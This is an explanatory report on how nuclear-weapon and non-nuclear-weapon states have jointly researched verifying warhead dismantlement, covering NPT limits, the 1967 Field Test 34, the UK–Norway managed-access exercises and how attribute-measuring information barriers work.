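# Joint Research by Nuclear-Weapon and Non-Nuclear-Weapon States on Verifying Warhead Dismantlement

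## Why would states without nuclear weapons help to verify dismantlement?

Nuclear disarmament verification means checking that a state is giving up its nuclear weapons as promised. The hardest part is giving inspectors good reason to believe that a real warhead was dismantled, without revealing how to build one. For decades only nuclear-weapon states worked on this, by inspecting one another or studying the problem on their own. In 2007 Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began working on it with the United Kingdom, a nuclear-weapon state, and many other states have since joined similar projects. They have written procedures, built instruments and held exercises, almost always with surrogates, which are harmless objects or radioactive sources that stand in for a warhead or its parts. Inspectors have not yet used these methods on a real warhead under a treaty.

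The joint research continues at a bad time for arms control. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that by April 2026 the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals had expired with nothing in its place. They worry that states will lose the necessary skills before anyone wants a new agreement.

### Warheads and dismantlement

A nuclear warhead contains fissile material (plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both), conventional high explosive and many electrical and mechanical parts inside a casing. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) outlines how the United States and Russia take one apart. The military retires the weapon and ships it to a special plant. Workers there remove the nuclear and explosive core from the casing, then separate the explosive from the fissile material. The US Department of Energy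 defines "dismantlement" as that last separation. At Pantex, the American plant in Texas, the whole process takes between five days and three weeks.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has used a looser definition, "making unusable as a weapon", according to *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of the British research programme. Neither definition covers disposition, which means storing the material afterwards, diluting it or burning it as reactor fuel. A state that has dismantled a warhead still has the material to build another, so someone has to monitor that material.

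### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 (Heireng and Enger, 2010, *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime*).

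Three articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty set the terms for any joint inspection. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear weapons, or "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to acquire such weapons, or to seek or accept help in making them. A careless inspection could therefore put both states in breach if the host revealed information that helped the visitor make a weapon. Article VI obliges every member, including those without nuclear weapons, to pursue negotiations in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

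Interpretations of Article I differ. Anderson and colleagues report a common view that inspectors who learn something about a weapon's design may not pass it on. The British government and some others take the stricter view that the inspection must not reveal any such information to the inspector. The first reading would let a trusted inspector see design information and keep it secret. The stricter one requires some safeguard that hides this information from inspectors from non-nuclear-weapon states, and nearly all the joint research has assumed that such a safeguard is needed.

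### From missiles to warheads

Past treaties between Washington and Moscow dealt mostly with missiles, submarines and bombers. Mayhew and colleagues explain that negotiators mainly wanted to rule out a surprise first strike, and a warhead in a storage bunker cannot be used in one. Delivery vehicles are also big enough for satellites to find, and the first agreements, in 1972, relied only on satellites and other national intelligence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles introduced on-site inspection, which became far more detailed under the START treaty of 1991. Warheads were included in the totals indirectly, through counting rules. Inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, but they did not follow a warhead into storage or watch its dismantlement.

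New START, signed in 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side but left many other warheads uncounted. Heireng and Enger cite estimates from the end of 2009 that put the total at about 9,400 warheads for the United States and 13,000 for Russia.

Undeclared warheads would matter more after deeper cuts. Hiding a tenth of its warheads matters much less when a state has 4,000 than when it has 100, and once every state has promised to have none, one or two hidden weapons could be decisive. Mayhew and colleagues therefore expect the next stage of arms control to involve counting warheads themselves. Warheads are small, so satellites would help less, and inspectors would have to go further into working military sites.

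The idea that scrutiny must tighten as the number of weapons falls goes back at least to 1961 and one of President Kennedy's science advisers. The logic is sound, but governments have not followed it. Cliff and colleagues note that the 1991 treaty came with elaborate inspections, the 2002 treaty had no verification provisions, and stringent checks returned in 2010.

### For and against letting them in

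If only Russia and the United States check each other's dismantlement, everyone else has to take their word for the result. Heireng and Enger, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, argue that this is not enough and that a wider group of overseers would give disarmament legitimacy it otherwise lacks. Norway's defence ministry funded their study to find a role for Norway, so the favourable conclusion is unsurprising, but the argument is still reasonable.

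Non-nuclear-weapon states also have a claim to take part. They agreed to forgo nuclear weapons partly in exchange for the promise in Article VI of the NPT to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and verification would let them check whether the nuclear-weapon states are keeping it. The NPT also requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which involve declarations, visits, seals and sampling, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. It does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states. Countries that have opened their laboratories to inspectors for decades may reasonably ask to inspect the nuclear-weapon states in return.

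Weapon states also have something to gain. The 2005 NPT review conference ended without an agreed result, partly because many members thought the five nuclear-weapon states had lost interest in disarmament. Des Browne, who became British defence secretary the next year, writes in his preface to Cliff and colleagues' study that weapon states had to be seen to act on disarmament if they wanted the rest of the world united against proliferation.

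However, involving more states increases the risk of leaks. Any additional inspector might pass on sensitive information, and details that are harmless to show a Russian weapons designer may be just what a newcomer to weapons design lacks. Hosts also have military reasons for secrecy, since data good enough to verify a weapon's location are good enough to target it. Inspections are also expensive, and Mayhew and colleagues give cost as the main reason Washington and Moscow let the 1991 treaty lapse and negotiated one with lighter inspections. A 1997 US Department of Energy study, summarised by Anderson and colleagues, found that full monitoring inside a working weapons plant would disrupt it badly enough to make a separate building worth considering. Heireng and Enger concede that when transparency conflicts with non-proliferation, non-proliferation usually takes priority.

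These objections mean that an inspector from a non-nuclear-weapon state will see less than one from a nuclear-weapon state might. That doesn't make participation impossible, but an inspector's signature is worth little if the inspector saw very little. The case for including these states therefore depends on whether there are methods that let an inspector learn enough while seeing almost nothing.

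### The working vocabulary

In research on verifying dismantlement, the host is the state whose warheads and sites are under inspection. The inspector is whoever checks the host's declaration, whether a state, a team or an international organisation. Managed access means negotiated rules for what inspectors may see, carry, measure and record inside a sensitive site. These rules can cover details such as which corridor inspectors walk down and whose pencil they use.

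An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes a measurement, keeps it secret, and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the idea between 1996 and 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Because the host and the inspector are suspicious of each other, the host needs assurance that the device is safe to use and leaks no secrets (certification), and the inspector needs assurance that it works as designed and shows the true result (authentication).

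Chain of custody is the unbroken record, kept with seals, tags and surveillance, that an item is the same one as before and that nobody has altered it. Without it, inspectors who had made a convincing measurement of one container could not tell whether a container that arrived later was the same one with its contents unchanged.

### Field Test 34

The United States met the same difficulty forty years before the British and Norwegians did, and measured it. In the 1960s it offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000. The Soviet Union replied that this was not disarmament, so in 1965 the United States proposed that both sides get the material by destroying weapons with inspectors present. Officials wanted to know how much those inspectors would learn. The job of finding out went to a programme that the Defense Department and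 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had run since 1963 to try out possible disarmament measures, according to FAS's *Project CLOUD GAP*, a collection of declassified records.

The test ran from June to October 1967 at four working weapons plants. The final report, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, mixed in four identical batches of eighteen. Twenty-six inspectors, all but one serving officers, worked in teams of two or four. They had to call each object real unless they could give a reason for doubting it. The organisers used four kinds of fake, three designed to be detected at successively higher levels of access and the fourth designed to pass at every level.

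| Access to the weapon | Fakes spotted | All calls correct | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside only: look, measure, weigh | 3% | 48% | 34 |
| 2. Also open access doors, Geiger counter | 40% | 68% | 41 |
| 3. Also photographs, neutron and gamma-ray instruments | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| 4. Also X-ray plates | 62% | 80% | 112 |

The result in the first row is worse than it looks, because an inspector could have scored 56 percent by calling every item real without examining any. Even with X-rays, no team judged a whole batch correctly, and the teams accepted more than a third of the fakes as real. Scores depended mostly on how much access the inspectors had, and little on the size of the team.

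The last column covers the whole exercise, from the first tour of a plant to the analysis of the recovered metal, and it counts some secrets more than once. Without the repeats, the lowest level exposed 33 items and the highest, which gave much more access, exposed 60. The items were not equally valuable, however. A panel of anonymous weapons experts scored what each level of weapon inspection would be worth to a foreign state, either the Soviet Union or a country without nuclear weapons "such as Sweden". The average score rose from 8.6 at the lowest level to 97 with X-rays and 445 for complete access to the disassembly, which the field teams never had. When they ranked only what each level added, the experts thought X-rays would tell the Soviet Union more than radiation readings would, but that the radiation readings would tell a country like Sweden more. A safeguard designed against a rival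 superpower may therefore not suit a partner without nuclear weapons.

Many of the leaks occurred without inspectors examining a weapon. Inspectors worked out classified facts from tools and from empty shipping containers that count as unclassified on their own. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a room that staff had already cleaned, and analyzing it revealed another secret. Managed access therefore has to control what inspectors can carry out, including dust on their shoes, as well as what they can see.

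The inspectors did worst in the laboratory. The hosts secretly tampered with 187 of the operations inspectors used to check uranium and plutonium samples, and the inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment broke or staff made mistakes. In one case, a technician remarked in front of them that someone had changed a part of the instrument the night before. Three professional scientists, brought in at the end as the best available opposition, caught nothing. The agency still considered a 4 percent detection rate a substantial risk for a host that cheated. Its recommendation that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory is more revealing, and is an early statement of why authentication matters.

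The agency estimated that a purpose-built plant, with masked weapons and blended uranium, would cut the number of secrets exposed at the lowest level of access to one, but confidence that the weapons were real would then be very low. At the X-ray level, the same plant would still expose 59 secrets. In a paper exercise where laboratory staff judged written descriptions, only complete access gave correct answers every time.

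The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, was more sceptical still. In a November 1967 memorandum, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*, its staff saw no way to be certain that a weapon was real "short of firing the devices", which they thought neither acceptable nor sensible. They also doubted that it mattered under the American proposal whether real weapons had gone into the plant, so long as the agreed uranium and plutonium reached peaceful use. That is reasonable for a treaty on material but not for one on warheads, because a state could hand over metal from its stores and keep the weapons.

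The test had limits as a guide to joint inspection. All the inspectors were Americans with some training in nuclear weapons or chemistry, and they still picked up only 56 percent of the classified information in front of them. The plants hung curtains around unrelated work but made no attempt to hide the secrets of the test weapons themselves, and no instrument had an information barrier. What the agency measured was the rate at which inspectors buy confidence with secrets when they simply look and measure. The later projects have tried to find a better rate. Leaving aside expert groups at the United Nations, the main ones are:

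- 2007–2015: the UK–Norway Initiative, the first joint work of this kind between a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state.
- 2014 onwards: the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a much larger group with members of both kinds.
- 2015–2019: the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership of Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- 2019 and 2022: the Franco-German exercises, known as NuDiVe, at Jülich in Germany.

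## What happened in the UK–Norway exercises?

The UK–Norway Initiative grew out of a British offer at the 2005 NPT review conference to work with other governments on verifying dismantlement. British officials brought several years of national research to the conference. Cliff and colleagues report that this work included a mock inspection in May 2002 at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), in the area where staff assemble and dismantle the country's warheads. The British judged the disruption and security implications considerable, but still concluded that Britain should accommodate such inspections wherever possible.

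Norway took up the offer and formed a study group on disarmament in 2006. Late that year, the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority and the British Ministry of Defence began a technical exchange with help from VERTIC (the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre), a non-governmental organisation in London. Norwegian reviewers began by criticising the British papers as fragmented and too focused on technology that was already available. They also pointed out that scientists in nuclear-weapon states had done most of the work on information barriers and published little of it. Other countries might therefore distrust even a barrier that worked perfectly, so the reviewers wanted non-nuclear-weapon states to join the design work early.

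In early 2007 four Norwegian institutions met the UK Ministry of Defence, AWE and VERTIC to plan joint work. The Norwegian institutions were the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the seismic research centre NORSAR and the Radiation Protection Authority. The group agreed on an unclassified programme with two parts, a jointly designed information barrier and a series of managed access exercises. The British defence ministry and the Norwegian foreign ministry paid for it, according to *NWS and NNWS*, slides by Høibråten (2011), one of the Norwegian scientists. The Norwegians wanted to learn how a country like theirs could add to confidence in another state's disarmament. Cliff and colleagues write that an important British aim was to show non-nuclear-weapon states how complicated verification is, and that workable inspection procedures would be a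 bonus.

VERTIC served as independent observer. According to *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009), it also advised on how to proceed, drew on examples from other treaties, explained the work to the public and assessed whether the project was meeting its goals. Cliff and his co-authors wrote their study for VERTIC, with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. VERTIC was not entirely detached, since it had helped to start the project and received funding from both governments. Its account is nevertheless franker than the governments' own, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010), and differs from it on one important point.

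### Keeping the research itself within the treaty

Before the partners could rehearse an inspection, they had to make sure that the rehearsal would not breach Articles I and II of the NPT. Each government assessed its obligations at the start and went on doing so as the work proceeded. Norway and the United Kingdom describe four precautions:

- The two countries exchanged roles. Norway played the nuclear-weapon state and the United Kingdom played the inspecting state without such weapons.
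- The exercises took place in Norway.
- The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that cannot fuel a bomb, in place of plutonium.
- The planners put together an imaginary weapons plant from generic building blocks that any such plant might contain.

The exchange of roles was probably the most important of these. The Norwegian hosts had no warhead secrets to reveal, so they protected information they had chosen to treat as secret. Some risk remained because British experts helped write the scenario, and the sequence of dismantlement steps was based on real operations, although Norway then altered the sequence. British players could also have revealed something by how they reacted to a Norwegian guess. When the hosts refused one request, the British said only that a real host would decide case by case and would probably refuse too.

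This protection limited what the first exercises could show. The British playing the inspectors already had a weapon state's knowledge, so the exercises could not show how much an inspector from a country like Norway would learn, or fail to notice, at a British plant.

### The familiarization visit, December 2008

In the scenario, the Kingdom of Torland (played by Norway) had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and had invited the Republic of Luvania (played by the United Kingdom) to verify the dismantlement of one. The Odin was a 30-kiloton plutonium bomb dropped from aircraft. The planners gave both countries histories, economies and security worries, and Torland a record of nuclear tests. They wrote a verification procedure setting out each side's rights and conduct, but never wrote the treaty between the two countries, the "Portland Pact". Dismantlement would count as complete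 when the bomb's pit, its fissile core, reached a monitored store.

After a dry run in November 2008, the British team came in December to tour the site and negotiate. They looked for weak points in the chain of custody by asking about explosives stores, corridors, loading areas and the final repository. They had rehearsed at home and applied pressure from the start. They told their hosts that Luvania would accept only a plan that could survive international scrutiny.

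The Norwegians negotiated cautiously. They answered questions with prepared presentations, referred matters to higher authority, and agreed to many things only "in principle", which let them back out later. Their caution also made sense for security. Answers that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined, so a host may want to see all the requests before granting any.

The inspectors asked to take an information barrier reading on the bomb outside its container, arguing that they would then know the reading came from the bomb and not from something else in the container. Torland refused, suspecting a ploy to get a longer look at the bomb's shape and casing. The inspectors later admitted that this had been part of their motive.

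A small joint group drafted the resulting Framework Monitoring Agreement. The inspectors had insisted on two lines of defence at every stage, so that if a seal failed, for example, another measure would still be in place. The draft lacked detail, so the planners supplied the missing details outside the game by circulating the minutes of an imaginary workshop. Many British players never read them. When the teams met again in June, they found that many details still needed negotiation.

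### The monitoring visit, June 2009

The second visit took several days, at a Norwegian nuclear site that the planners presented as Torland's "atomic weapons laboratory". Each morning the teams met in the inspector station, an office in the low-security area where the British could use their own equipment, analyse data and write reports. They then passed through a control point into the high-security area.

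The inspectors carried almost nothing in. Torland's guards checked their identities, took their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. The ban on personal items included tissues, although several inspectors had severe colds. If any inspector kept a forbidden item, Torland would cancel the visit. Both teams agreed to pretend that the inspectors also changed into clothes supplied by the host, and that there were background checks, surveillance cameras and certification of equipment.

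Inside, the inspectors could see containers and the rooms before and after dismantlement, but never the dismantlement itself. A few also saw the bomb's outer casing. Covers hid sensitive equipment, markings showed where inspectors could not go, and escorts went with them. Torland gave them redacted papers listing serial numbers, dimensions, dates and signatures, and they could check some of these details against the casing. They took notes on numbered notepads with the host's pens, and Torland collected and read the notes before releasing them. Photographs of inspectors beside the relevant items served as proof that they had been there. The two sides held the measurement data jointly until Torland released it.

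Because the inspectors could not watch the work, they tried to control everything that went into or came out of the area around it:

1. They swept the empty dismantlement area with hand-held gamma and neutron detectors, looking for hidden sources or material, and then sealed it.
2. The teams used the information barrier on the closed container that held the bomb. A green light meant that the declared material was present.
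3. Torland's staff took the bomb apart in stages, out of sight. The inspectors checked all people, equipment and containers crossing the boundary, except for sealed containers declared to hold the weapon or its components.
4. After each stage the teams used the barrier on the container said to hold the pit, and ordinary radiation detectors on all the others. A green light on one and no radiation from the rest suggested that the material had gone where the host said it had.
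5. The inspectors sealed the pit's container. At the end they swept the area again for anything left behind, and the pit went to the monitored store.

The host supplied the seals, so it could in principle have made duplicates. To guard against this, the inspectors coated each seal in the inspector station with glitter-filled adhesive, which sets in a random pattern. They photographed the pattern when they applied the seal and again when they checked it, then flicked between the two images on their own computers to reveal any differences. The comparison worked well, but the seals had practical problems. Some peeled off painted walls, others were in places that were hard to photograph, and the inspectors never managed to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. Applying and checking so many seals also took a lot of time.

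At one point the inspectors found some of the seals disturbed. Notional camera footage showed that an employee who had not been briefed about the exercise had pulled on a door. Cliff and colleagues count this in favour of cameras as a second line of defence, but because the cameras were notional, the incident is better evidence of the need to brief staff than of the value of cameras.

Torland had trouble keeping control of the measurements. Under the agreement, its own staff would take them all while the inspectors supervised. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that inspectors sometimes outnumbered hosts and could have taken readings unsupervised, but according to Cliff and colleagues, misunderstandings led Torland to let the inspectors take every measurement themselves. Both accounts attribute some of the trouble to staffing. Guards and plant workers shared the escorting without clear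 responsibilities, and there were too few of them to watch the visitors and help with the inspection at the same time.

Through bargaining, the teams settled disputes over building plans, photographs, serial numbers, measurements of the weapon and which surfaces could take a seal. Torland's general rule was to allow a request unless it could find a national security or non-proliferation reason to refuse. Its head of security objected strongly and wanted the inspectors to justify each request instead. Tempers rose at times, and the Norwegians accused the British of asking for more access just to see how far they could go. Torland became stricter as requests went beyond the original agreement.

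Both sides still had reasons to agree. Torland had issued the invitation and did not want to look obstructive. The British began in the stronger negotiating position, but by June they felt the pressure shifting to them, because outsiders would judge whether they could carry out the agreed plan.

### How much the result was worth

Luvania's inspectors reported an unbroken chain of custody and a green light each of the four times they used the barrier. They had high confidence that the objects declared as the Odin weapon had gone through the declared process. Torland replied that it had lost no secrets and that the requests had been reasonable.

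The inspectors' finding applies only to the object as declared, because nothing they did could establish that it was an Odin bomb. The barrier detected only the presence of the cobalt standing in for plutonium, and a host can forge documents. The initialisation problem is the difficulty of establishing that the first item presented as a warhead really is one. Norway and the United Kingdom left this problem unsolved, and said it was unclear what part a non-nuclear-weapon state could play in solving it.

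Even the claim about chain of custody should be discounted somewhat. Cliff and colleagues thought the inspectors could have only "some confidence" that a warhead had been dismantled, and that the host's openness helped raise it to "high". Unlike the organisers of Field Test 34, the UK–Norway planners included no cheating, so there is no detection rate to compare with the inspectors' confidence. Norway and the United Kingdom themselves noticed several moments when a host could have diverted material. They also worried that the covered tools in the dismantlement area, which inspectors could not seal, might have concealed a shielded container.

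For a similar reason, Torland's assurance that its secrets were safe is weak evidence. The secrets were invented, and the exercise produced no count of what inspectors had learned. The hosts had also lost control of measurements they were supposed to take themselves.

An exercise of this kind is much better at finding practical faults. A seal that comes off a painted wall when the box contains cobalt would also come off if it contained plutonium, and a host with too few escorts would have the same problem at a real plant. The visits also showed that a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state could negotiate, carry out and jointly report on a detailed inspection.

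### A less helpful host, December 2010

The Norwegian site was not a high-security facility, so Torland had applied its security rules lightly. For the next exercise, the partners moved to an AWE site in Britain and exchanged roles again, so that each country now played its real part. To stay within the NPT, they used a low-security building unconnected with dismantlement. AWE's security and facility staff added checkpoints and procedures like those of a typical weapons complex. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* describes the exercise.

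The planners told the British hosts to put security first, to react to requests without volunteering help, and to behave as if they had little experience of inspections. The Norwegian team included people who had worked as chemical weapons or safeguards inspectors, or had hosted the earlier exercises. They had one day to negotiate, a second to visit a store where a bomb in its container would arrive for inspection, and a third to discuss the results.

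The negotiations went badly for the inspectors, who had expected a full briefing, plans of the building and access to every relevant area, and had wanted to confirm the location by satellite navigation. Torland refused to provide the plans or allow the location readings. It withheld details of the container because the container was part of the weapon's physical protection, and it would not discuss transport. It was wary even of background radiation readings, which might reveal what else went on in the building.

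Torland also limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, citing rules on explosives and radiation. The rules were a genuine part of the scenario, but small, short visits were also easier for the security staff to manage. Participants in 2008 had already recognised that a cynical host could use safety to justify limits it wanted for other reasons. Inspectors who do not know the regulations have little chance of telling whether safety requires a limit.

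The Norwegians then had less time to inspect than they had expected, because they took "the facility" to mean the room with the container, while the British meant the whole building, including the area where visitors put on protective clothing. Changing used up much of the 75 minutes. Splitting the team into two groups also left inspectors in different buildings, which made it hard for them to communicate.

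Host staff operated all the equipment, so the teams tried a way to check the seals. Torland offered a batch of an agreed type, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away and tested it to destruction. The host carried the other in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight until the seals went onto the container. Because Torland could not predict which seals the inspectors would test, tampering with any of them risked detection. But both sides lost sight of the bag at some points, and a dishonest host could have swapped the seals then. Torland had brought in additional escorts this time, but they still struggled to manage the sealing.

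| | Norway, 2008–09 | United Kingdom, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Host and inspector | Norway hosts, UK inspects | UK hosts, Norway inspects |
| Task | Agree a plan, then follow one mock bomb through dismantlement | Visit one store and consider a plan |
| Instructions to the host | Collaborate | Put security first and volunteer little |
| Security at the site | Light | Several layers, imitating a weapons complex |
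| Inspectors' confidence | High | Low |

The Initiative's report attributes much of the difference in confidence to the host's attitude, and concludes that a cooperative host makes verification easier. That is plausible, but the roles, site, task and security rules also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attitude. The report also credits the Norwegians with completing their objectives. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), which Norway and the United Kingdom wrote for the next review conference, gives a more critical account that fits the events better. It states that the inspectors left with an incomplete picture, could not identify routes for diverting material, and had not developed a suitable inspection strategy.

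By 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom had also moved away from relying on a helpful host. They now argued that only agreed and unambiguous procedures could protect a verification regime if either side changed its behaviour. They expected inspectors to need several preparatory visits, and hosts to need time to change their working rules and get the consent of safety regulators. They also suggested that hosts ask why a piece of information is secret. A host that reveals how it guards a building can change those arrangements afterwards, but it has no similar remedy after revealing a weapon design.

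### Confidence in the process, and trust in the people

In December 2011 the partners presented their work in London to delegates from twelve non-nuclear-weapon states, with American specialists present. The delegates found the scenario realistic but warned that real inspections might be more hostile, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop*. They thought that players from other cultures might get different results, and that the Norwegians' excellent English had helped. No one could say how much confidence would be enough or how to measure it.

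The partners took that problem to researchers at King's College London, among them Hassan Elbahtimy, a co-author of the VERTIC study. The researchers distinguished confidence from trust, which the earlier reports had tended to conflate. They defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about someone else's motives. How much two states trust each other does not determine how well they can detect cheating. Norway and the United Kingdom warned in 2015 that familiarity can lead inspectors to mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the process. Relations between the teams had grown friendlier during the 2009 visit, so the visit's "high confidence" may have come partly from this mistake.

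From 2013 the researchers ran simulations in Norway with university students as players. They had held six by April 2015, with participants from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The students first attended lectures and a mission briefing so that confusion about the rules would not distort the results. Brunts (2020), reviewing the book that came out of the project, describes a scenario in which inspectors visited a dismantlement facility where the chain of custody had already been broken. The inspectors had not seen the break, and the two sides discussed its cause and negotiated over whether they could accept it.

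The exercises put the players in a position where the evidence was not conclusive and they had to decide how far to believe the other side. The organisers controlled both the technical information and the human factors, and observed how these affected the inspectors' assessment. They collected the players' views through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and feedback during play. The material was qualitative (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016, *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*).

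Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues concluded in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* that trust has a "subtle but powerful role" in verification, and that treating the process as purely technical could be dangerous. Inspectors' view of the host influenced what they assumed about anything they could not observe. The simulations are good evidence that this happens, but they cannot show how large the effect is or whether experienced inspectors would be less prone to it than students.

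The authors called for more work on adversarial relationships and deception. Brunts expects trust to matter far more in those conditions, although that is a guess. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence between participants was easy to disrupt in a separate British and American exercise in 2010 and 2011, which is limited evidence that good relations can be fragile.

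When Norway and the United Kingdom reported to the review conference in April 2015, they planned to continue and to bring in more partners. They had come to think that they could not judge an inspection of one building without knowing the treaty's purpose and what the host had declared about the rest of its weapons complex. The four-country Quad replaced the two-country phase that year. Chambers (2020) lists the Quad in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics* as the next step in the British programme.

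## How can an instrument answer yes or no without showing what it measured?

The inspectors in the 2009 exercise could not watch the dismantlement. To check that a closed container held the declared material, they relied on a green light from an instrument that Britain and Norway had designed together. Before building such an instrument, the two sides agree on an attribute, a general property of the declared item such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. The instrument's information barrier hides everything except whether the item has that attribute.

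### From radiation to a light

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons. Mayhew and colleagues note that detectors can collect this radiation from a few metres away, so nobody has to open the container. Plutonium has several isotopes, which are forms of the element with different atomic weights, and each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, describes weapon plutonium as generally at least 93 percent plutonium-239. Most of the rest is plutonium-240. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel has a much larger share of plutonium-240, so the ratio between the two isotopes is a good test of whether plutonium is weapons-grade. The test goes like this:

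1. The host puts the closed container in front of a detector, often a cooled germanium crystal. Each gamma ray that the crystal absorbs produces an electrical pulse, and the size of the pulse depends on the energy of the ray.
2. Electronics sort the pulses by energy into a spectrum, a graph with peaks at the energies typical of each isotope. One useful pair of peaks is at about 642 kiloelectronvolts for plutonium-240 and 646 for plutonium-239. A cheap detector would blur them into one.
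3. A computer fits curves to the peaks, counts the rays in each and calculates the ratio of the isotopes.
4. The computer compares the ratio with a threshold that both sides agreed on beforehand.
5. A green light comes on if the ratio is on the right side of the threshold, and a red light if it is not.

The calculation in the third step is short. The two energies are so close that the container weakens both kinds of ray almost equally, and the detector is about equally sensitive to both. The ratio of atoms is then roughly

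N₂₄₀ / N₂₃₉ = (C₂₄₀ / C₂₃₉) × (λ₂₃₉ b₂₃₉) / (λ₂₄₀ b₂₄₀)

where C is the number of counts in the peak, λ is the rate at which the isotope decays, and b is the fraction of decays that produce that particular gamma ray. Anyone can look up λ and b, so the counts are the only secret in the formula.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1, meaning at least ten atoms of plutonium-239 for every atom of plutonium-240. Plutonium with 93 percent plutonium-239 and 6 percent plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 0.065, so the light is green. Reactor plutonium with 60 percent and 24 percent has a ratio of 0.4, so the light is red. An inspector who sees green learns only that the ratio is below 0.1.

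The host has two reasons to hide everything except the light that gives the yes-or-no answer. Norway and the United Kingdom point out that a state may treat the exact isotopic composition of its weapon material as secret. The spectrum can also reveal how a warhead is built, because the materials around the plutonium absorb and scatter some of the gamma rays. An information barrier must therefore enclose the detector, the spectrum and the calculation. In *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, MacArthur, Langner and colleagues recommend several layers of hardware, software and procedure, so that no single failure can reveal secret information.

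The threshold also has to stay fixed. If inspectors could change it between readings, each answer could halve the range of possible values for the ratio, and ten answers would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width.

### What inspectors learn from a green light

If the instrument works, a green light shows that there is plutonium in front of the detector and that its isotopic ratio is within the agreed limit. It doesn't show how much plutonium there is, what shape it has, or whether explosive surrounds it. The initialisation problem therefore remains, because the plutonium could have come from the host's stores. NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) acknowledges this limit for the British and Norwegian device, which could show only that an item was consistent with being a nuclear weapon.

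Checking more attributes makes a fake harder to build but doesn't rule one out. Persbo and Bjorningstad think inspectors may be able to spot a fake with fairly high certainty, but could prove that an item is real only by opening it and checking it against a clear guide, which no host would allow. They conclude that any scheme must accept some uncertainty. The agreed limits also involve a compromise. According to Mayhew and colleagues, a very narrow range of acceptable values may reveal too much about the item, while a very wide one makes it easier to pass off some other radioactive material as a warhead.

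A red light is hard to interpret too. The host may have presented a fake, but stray radiation, shielding inside the container or a faulty detector could also cause it. The data that would identify the cause are behind the barrier, where the inspector cannot see them. A treaty would need to specify in advance what happens after a red light and how many repeat measurements the host may request.

A stricter approach compares each item with a template, which is a stored measurement or a reference item of the same declared type. Some researchers hope to do this with zero-knowledge protocols, which would reveal only whether the items match.

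### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed the attribute method for international inspectors to use in the Trilateral Initiative. The American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA launched the initiative in Vienna on 17 September 1996 (Nicholas, 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*). Both countries had more weapon material than they needed and were considering how to place some of it permanently under IAEA monitoring. The United States had already put ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards in 1993, but it could withdraw this material at any time.

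Much of the surplus was in secret forms, including intact weapon components. Converting it into ordinary metal or oxide would have removed the secrets, but Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative, warned that decades could pass before inspectors saw any of it. The partners therefore looked for a way to measure the components without converting them. They considered every possible method, starting with those the IAEA used in non-nuclear-weapon states, and concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so they turned to attributes and information barriers.

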